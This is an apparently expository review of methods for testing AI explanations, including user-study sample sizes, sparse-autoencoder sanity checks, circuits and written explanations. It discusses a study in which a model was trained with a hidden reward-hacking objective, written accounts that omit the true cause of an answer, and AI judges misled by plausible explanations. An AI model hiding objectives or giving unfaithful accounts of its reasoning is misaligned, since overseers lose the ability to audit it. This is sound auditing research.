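*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tests whether more correct explanations produce more understanding. It describes earlier experiments in which wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy, especially non-experts'. But those experiments measured how well people and AI performed together, so the explanations might have changed how much people relied on the AI rather than how well they understood it. The paper therefore measures understanding by having participants predict the AI's output.

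It also describes images as less suitable for such a test, because people's intuitions about a picture can affect what they infer from an explanation. A study with unfamiliar data would therefore better isolate what people learn from the explanation, but one with X-rays would better represent the engineer's job.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose half the engineers who work without maps detect that a classifier relies on the tag, and the tester hopes that maps will raise this to 65%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each engineer judges one classifier, the number needed in each group is approximately

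$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With $p_1=0.50$ and $p_2=0.65$, this gives

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.25+0.2275)}{0.0225}\approx166,$$

and a slightly more careful formula gives 170. The study therefore needs about 340 people, or about 510 if a third group sees an edge detector's output. To detect a rise to only 60%, it would need about 385 people per group.

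A study with 27 people in each group would detect the rise to 65% only about one time in five, so finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence that the maps didn't help.

A study needs fewer people if each one judges several classifiers, but not proportionally fewer, because one person's answers tend to be similar. If each person makes $m$ judgements and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the study needs about $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many judgements as it would if each person made only one. With 10 judgements each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so each group needs about 476 judgements, or 48 people.

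The tester also needs several defective classifiers and several sound ones. If all 340 people judge the same two classifiers, the result may depend on peculiarities of those two. Choosing the main outcome and the method of analysis beforehand also helps, because a study with many explanations and ratings will usually contain a statistically significant difference somewhere.

### Simulated participants and AI judges

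Recruiting hundreds of engineers or radiologists is expensive, so some researchers replace them with language models. *ConSim* (2025) gives a language model concept-based explanations of a classifier and tests whether they help it predict the classifier's outputs. This allows much larger experiments, and the paper cites evidence that conclusions from simulated users tend to correlate with those from human studies. It presents the simulations as an approximation that could justify a later human study but not replace it.

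A simulated participant may succeed without using the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its subtitle, "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations". For example, a language model can probably guess from a film review alone how a sentiment classifier will label it. The controls Hase and Bansal used for people therefore apply here too, particularly the baseline without explanations and the balance between the classifier's correct and incorrect outputs.

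Another substitute is an AI judge, which gives a verdict on an answer or explanation instead of predicting an output. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that accept both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers changed only the accompanying explanation.

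Without an explanation, the judges rejected an average of 42.4% of wrong answers. When an ordinary justification accompanied the answer, they rejected only 29.7%. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rejection rate slightly more, while deliberately persuasive arguments lowered it no more on average than the ordinary justification. Judges accepted between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once those answers came with a plausible explanation.

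The judges also rejected fewer of the correct answers, 12.6% compared with 23.3% without an explanation. Putting these average rates into the formulas above gives a $d'$ of 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with one, while $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations made the judges more likely to accept answers but barely changed their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so it largely hid the drop in the share of wrong answers the judges caught.

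The effect varied by judge and dataset. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded little to the content of explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at distinguishing right from wrong answers on the main test, but became more accepting on a separate dataset. Telling the judges to be cautious or to solve the question first gave limited or inconsistent protection.

These judges assessed answers to questions about images, not whether a classifier relied on a spurious signal, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the engineer's case. But if she asks an AI judge whether her classifier is fit for release and includes a fluent account of how it examines the lungs, the judge may likewise approve it because the account sounds reasonable.

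She can test for this by giving the judge several sound and several tag-reliant classifiers, with and without explanations, and calculating $d'$ and $c$. Generic text with no specific content is a better control than explanations taken from unrelated questions. Cai and colleagues found that the unrelated explanations made judges much more likely to reject answers, whereas generic text had only a small effect. Comparing against an unrelated explanation could therefore make an ordinary one seem more persuasive than it is. If the judge passes, it could help her choose which explanation methods to include in a study with engineers, and the first results from that study would show whether the judge's results were a good guide.

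## Applying the tests to explanations of language models

Adebayo and colleagues said in 2018 that their approach could apply to any explanation method, though they tested it on saliency maps. Explanations of language models are a useful test of that claim because researchers often produce them without making a map of the input.

Suppose the engineer's hospital group also uses a language model that reads doctors' notes and predicts whether the patient has pneumonia. Each note begins with a header that names the hospital, and she wants to know whether the model relies on it. As with the tag, she can swap headers and run the model again, so an explanation is useful only if she can learn something from it that she can't learn by swapping.

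### Three kinds of explanation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, the activations $x$. Each number usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes the list hard to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much longer list:

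$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. There are too many features to inspect by hand, so another language model usually reads the texts that most activate each feature and writes a label for it, such as "names of hospitals".

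A circuit is a subset of the model's components that researchers claim is responsible for some behaviour. The components are often attention heads, which move information between tokens. To find them, researchers run the model on a text and on an altered version of it, copy one component's activations from one run into the other, and measure the change in output.

The third kind of explanation is the model's own written account. The model either justifies an answer it has already given or writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

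The earlier tests need some translation for each kind:

| Test | Autoencoder features | Circuit | Written account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | Train the autoencoder on a network with random weights | Compare with the same number of heads chosen at random | Have a second model explain an answer it didn't give |
| Simple baseline | Average the activations of labelled examples, or write a prompt | Edit the text and rerun | Show the user the answer alone |
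| Planted answer | Train one model to rely on the header and a twin to ignore it | The same two models | The same two models |

The random control has to change the most for written explanations, because a language model with random weights writes gibberish. A second model that sees only the note and the answer serves the same purpose as the edge detector. If it explains the answer as convincingly as the first model does, the first model's explanation is no evidence that it had access to its own internals.

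### Features from a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the 2018 weight test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each model. These included the trained model, the same model before any training, and two versions in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these two also replaced the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and the other left them unchanged.

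They also needed a version in which the autoencoder should fail, so they kept the trained weights but fed the model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even when the same token was repeated.

The test used 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a new text were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the language model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the largest model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the version with fresh random vectors stayed near chance. On the smallest model, the random networks scored relatively lower.

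A random network can do so well because some of its features respond to a single word, which makes them easy to describe. One feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Others responded to "small" or "tasks". Each token has a fixed vector at the input, and a random layer turns it into another fixed vector, which the autoencoder can pick out.

To detect this, Heap and colleagues used entropy, which Hedström and colleagues had applied to the values in saliency maps, to measure how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. It rose in the later layers of the trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things, and tended to stay lower in the random models.

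This result differs from the 2018 one. With Guided Backpropagation, the explanation itself hardly changed when the weights became random. Here the features changed, and only their average score stayed the same. The invariance argument therefore applies to the score, so a high score is not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. As Heap and colleagues note, this doesn't discredit the features themselves.

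The descriptions were not necessarily wrong either, since the random network did respond to "Stark". This matters for the engineer, whose autoencoder may well find a clear "hospital name" feature but could have found one in an untrained model too, because the name is in the text. The feature shows that the information is present at that layer, but not whether the prediction uses it.

Heap and colleagues discuss some contrary evidence. Earlier researchers found that description scores did distinguish trained from random networks when the models had only one layer. Others found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs from chess because concepts in text already appear rarely and in recognisable words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not. The outcome of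 a random-weight control depends partly on the data, as it did with the digits and photographs in the image tests.

### Freezing the autoencoder instead of the model

One can also leave the language model alone and cripple the explanation method. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions that could learn only part of what they normally learn:

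- **Frozen decoder.** The features' directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that decide which texts activate a feature stay random, and only the threshold and the directions can change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

Most of the experiments used autoencoders with 73,728 features on a layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding a single feature that identifies a concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). The editing test checks, for example, whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

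The headline leans heavily on the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. In this model, activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start:

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,\qquad r\perp u .$$

Soft-frozen autoencoders can still learn a lot. The strictly frozen versions are a cleaner control, and they did worse on several measures. With one autoencoder design, explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces) was 0.85 when fully trained, 0.79 when soft-frozen, 0.58 with a frozen decoder, and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. On the editing test, another design scored 0.72 to 0.74 when fully trained and 0.57 to 0.62 with a frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only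 about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

On the concept test, full training does little or no better than even the strict versions. At one setting, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as full training, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept. So if the engineer searches 73,728 features and finds one that tracks hospital A, she should check how well the best of 73,728 random directions tracks it before reading much into the match.

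The third comparison in the procedure for saliency maps, a second run from a different random start, can also be applied to sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the same model and data, shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

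The other 70% of features could still be real. If the model had about 440,000 real features and each run found a random 131,000 of them, every feature found would be real and the overlap would still be about 30%. But low overlap does limit what the engineer can conclude from a missing feature. If her autoencoder has no feature for the header, another run might have one.

### Planted answers

Random controls can provide evidence against an explanation method, but not evidence that its explanations are correct. Testing for correctness requires already knowing the correct explanation.

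Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They tested four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 features. When every direction was equally common, three of the designs reproduced about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

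They then made some directions far rarer than others, as seems to happen in real text. All four designs now explained 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A rare direction contributes little to the average reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on the autoencoder to learn it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use autoencoders to find a behaviour that appears in one text out of 100,000.

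The result depends on how many directions there are relative to the number of dimensions. In the toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, with 512 directions in 256 dimensions, autoencoders recovered the directions almost perfectly when the penalty for activity was in the right range. Both experiments also assume that activations are sums of sparse directions, as the theory behind autoencoders holds. Failure under that assumption counts heavily against a method, but success wouldn't show that activations in real models have this structure.

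Testers have planted shortcuts similar to the tag in real text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this to test attribution methods, which score each word of the input. They inserted tokens that determined the label, checked that the classifier had learned to use them, and checked whether each method ranked those tokens at the top. Some of the most popular configurations of these methods did poorly even on the simplest shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues recommended repeating the procedure for every new combination of task and model.

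A planted behaviour can also be much broader than a single token. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data.

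The team that failed could only query the model, while the other three also had its weights and training data. Auditors with more access did better, but the game can't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because a team might have succeeded by searching the training data alone. To measure what the explanations add, a tester would give every team the same data and query access, and give only half of them the autoencoder. Some teams should also receive a twin of the model without the hidden objective. Otherwise teams could score well by always suspecting a hidden objective, just as participants could in a user study that includes only defective classifiers.

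### Does something simpler do as well?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders with simpler methods on two tasks. In concept detection, a method must determine whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In steering, it must make the model include the concept in its answers. The benchmark covers two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer.

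One of the simple methods, difference-in-means, takes a few lines of code. Average the activations for texts with the concept, and subtract the average for texts without it:

$$w=\overline{h^{+}}-\overline{h^{-}} .$$

To detect the concept in a new text, compute $h\cdot w$. To steer, add a multiple of $w$ to the activations. Steering with an autoencoder is closer to this than it looks. The user fixes one feature at a value $\alpha$ and leaves everything else alone, including the part of the activations the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The activations then change by

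$$(\alpha-z_f)\,d_f ,$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's current value and $d_f$ its direction. Both methods push the activations along a line, and they differ in how they choose it.

In the steering test, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the instruction.

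Prompting the model to include the concept was the best steering method, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. Autoencoders weren't competitive on either task, even though the concepts came from the autoencoders' own labels.

Those labels may be part of the problem. An autoencoder learns its features without labelled examples, and a language model labels the features afterwards. The simpler methods instead learn from up to 144 labelled examples of the concept. If a feature has the wrong label, steering with it fails, even though another feature in the dictionary may be suitable.

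*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) tests this explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features using the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active in most posts tagged "baseball" and in few others. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. With these changes, autoencoders came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but were still not fully competitive with prompting.

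The reply is convincing about labels, but its evidence comes from a selected set of features. Jørgensen and Hansen first filtered the features by a score that predicts how well they steer, and then kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. Their result shows that some features steer well, but a user who starts with a concept also needs to know how often a good feature for it exists.

They also suggest that prompting is an unfair comparison, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to compare ways of finding directions inside a model. But a user who wants a certain kind of answer would otherwise prompt the model for it, so prompting is the right control condition for that use.

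*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines detection under harder conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels. Autoencoders performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Simple baselines achieved similar results at finding spurious correlations, a use for which autoencoders had initially looked promising. However, Wu and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders gave the best trade-off for stopping a model from using regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in its code.

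Nearly all of these comparisons begin with a named concept. Difference-in-means needs examples of the concept, and a prompt has to mention it, so neither will lead the engineer to check the header if she has never thought of it. An autoencoder at least produces a list of features she can browse. The most important question for this method is whether people find unsuspected problems by browsing that list, which detection and steering scores don't measure.

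### Circuits and the words experts highlight

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, examined the second kind of explanation alongside saliency. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to recognise biased sentences in American news, using 2,762 sentences. Experts had marked the words that made a sentence biased.

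They measured plausibility as the agreement between a method's highlighted words and the experts', where 0.5 is chance. For the circuits, they masked the experts' words, which removed the evidence, and then restored the original activations of the 1 to 30 most influential attention heads. Let $\Delta P$ be the difference between the average predicted probability of bias for biased and unbiased sentences. The two measures are

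$$\text{retention}=\frac{\Delta P(\text{circuit only})}{|\Delta P(\text{full model})|},\qquad \text{rescue}=\Delta P(\text{circuit only})-\Delta P(\text{circuit removed}).$$

Suppose the full model has a gap of 0.60 and restoring the circuit alone gives a gap of 0.45. Retention is then 0.75. If removing the circuit from the intact model leaves a gap of 0.10, rescue is 0.35. If removal leaves 0.50, rescue is −0.05, which means the model still performs well without those heads.

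Plausibility and retention were not consistently related across eight trained models. The smaller RoBERTa model had the most plausible highlights in the study (0.687), but its retention was near zero. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model to attend to the experts' words, plausibility fell slightly to 0.674 and retention rose noticeably.

This is weak evidence for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. Eight models are too few to establish or exclude a relation, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Plausibility and retention also measure different explanations, the first a set of highlighted words and the second a set of attention heads, so low retention doesn't show that the highlighted words were the wrong ones. One could test the words by masking them and comparing the effect with that of masking random words.

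The reference labels are also unreliable. The annotators' agreement on which sentences were biased had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40, well below 0.667, the customary minimum for even tentative conclusions. The circuit measure also depends on the experts' choice of words, because it masks those words. If a classifier recognised biased sentences by some quirk of the newspaper they came from, masking the loaded adjectives would change little, and the search for influential heads would miss the heads that detect the quirk. The engineer would have the same problem if she masked only the symptoms in her doctors' notes.

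Two simple controls would make retention easier to interpret. The first is an empty circuit, with no heads restored. If the masked sentences alone still produce a gap of 0.30, retention starts at 0.5. The second is a circuit with the same number of heads, chosen at random. Thirty heads are about a fifth of the 144 in the smaller models but 8% of the 384 in the larger ones, so comparing retention at 30 heads partly compares the share of heads restored.

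### Asking the model for its reasons

A written account is the easiest explanation to get, and people find it persuasive. To test whether it is faithful, change something in the input that ought not to matter and see whether the answer changes. If it does, check whether the account mentions the change. For the engineer:

1. Take notes that the model answers with "no pneumonia" under a neutral header.
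2. Put hospital A's name in the header, changing nothing else, and ask for an answer and an explanation.
3. Among the notes whose answer switches to "pneumonia", count how many explanations mention the hospital.

Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons why tests that alter the input can mislead. A language model's answer to the same question may change from one run to the next, or because a comma is missing. When testers delete the words that an explanation cites, the model may still give the same answer from its general knowledge, or refuse to answer because the text has become strange. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

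Most of these problems require a better control condition. In an invented example, hospital A's name in the header changes the answer on 300 of 1,000 notes, and the explanation mentions the hospital in 60 of those, or 20%. When the engineer reruns the notes with the neutral header, 50 answers change anyway, so hospital A's name caused only about 250 of the changes. Even if all 60 mentions fall among those 250, the explanation mentions the hospital in at most about 24% of the cases where its name changed the answer. The engineer should request an explanation in both conditions, so that the request itself can't account for the difference.

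She also needs to count how often the explanations mention the hospital in notes where the header made no difference. If they mention it in 18% of those notes, she learns almost nothing from a mention, whatever the first count is. A model could get a perfect score in step 3 by mentioning every part of every note. She can test for this directly with the twin models. She fine-tunes one copy to rely on the header and another to ignore it, confirms the difference by swapping headers, and checks whether their explanations differ in the same way.

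Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model's written accounts reflect genuine introspection, because the model produces them by the same process as any other text, with no separate access to how it reached its answer. That is a good reason not to assume the accounts are faithful, but an account could still track the real cause, and these tests can measure whether it does. The measures need checking too, and Sun includes a framework for testing how reliable the existing ones are for chain of thought.

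### Useful arguments and testable claims

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued for judging written explanations by their actionability as well as their faithfulness. By actionability they mean how much an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and act on them. They keep faithfulness as a criterion because they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they also recommend treating a model's explanation as an argument for the reader to weigh, rather than valuing it for revealing how the model reached its conclusion.

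These two positions seem to conflict, but stating what the explanation is for resolves most of the conflict. Suppose the model diagnoses pneumonia and cites a five-day fever and crackling sounds in the left lung. A doctor can check both claims against the patient. If they are true, they support the diagnosis even if the model actually relied on the header, so an unfaithful explanation can still be useful to her. It is useless to the engineer, who needs to know whether the model used the header and can't find that out by examining the patient.

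The doctor still needs protection against arguments that are merely fluent. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. AI judges have shown a similar weakness. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest having the model present evidence for and against each diagnosis and leaving the decision to the doctor. A trial should compare this approach with giving doctors the same notes without the model, and include cases in which the model is wrong.

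In May 2026, Lee and colleagues set a different standard, requiring claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They list three ways current claims about features fall short. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once. The same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. And several features may appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to say which is the real cause. They mention a refusal feature that researchers had identified in chat conversations but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

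"Feature 4,211 represents the hospital" isn't yet a claim that anyone could refute. The engineer could rewrite it as three predictions:

- With the feature set to zero, swapping headers changes the diagnosis on fewer than one note in a hundred.
- Setting it to zero changes no more diagnoses on notes without a header than zeroing a random feature of similar activity does.
- Both results hold for notes from a hospital that she didn't use to find the feature.

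The first prediction could fail if the model has a second route from header to diagnosis, the second if the feature also carries medical information, and the third if the feature stands for one hospital's style of writing. If all three predictions hold, she has learned something she could use to repair the model and couldn't have learned by swapping headers alone. This is probably the best argument for looking inside a model she can already query.

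### Where the tests don't carry over cleanly

A tester can compare two saliency maps of the same film pixel by pixel, but the features of two autoencoders have no such correspondence. Researchers usually match each feature to its nearest counterpart by cosine similarity and apply a threshold, which can miss a feature that another run has split into several. Suppose one run has a single feature for "development", and another has separate features, at right angles, for economic and software development. If the first direction lies halfway between the other two, its cosine with each is about 0.71. With a threshold of 0.8, the tester would report the feature as missing, although the second run represents the same thing in more detail. Written explanations are even harder to compare, because two texts can share most of their words and give opposite reasons.

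Computing time is another obstacle. Training one autoencoder in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A full comparison of three designs at five levels of sparsity, each with one ordinary and three frozen versions, would need 60 runs, or about 30 days on one such processor, for a single layer of a small model. Most testers cannot retrain the language model itself on altered data. Fine-tuned twins take much less computing, but a behaviour added in a short final stage of training may be easier to find than one the model acquired gradually, so a method may work better on the twins than on an ordinary model.

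The open-ended tasks are the hardest to adapt. The engineer can list the possible answers to a question about headers, but an auditor can't list every goal a language model might have that its developers would object to. If the tester planted one behaviour and the auditor reports another, the report may be a false alarm or a real discovery. Someone then has to check it by building new inputs and predicting what the model will do with them, and the study has to count that work as part of the effort the method requires.
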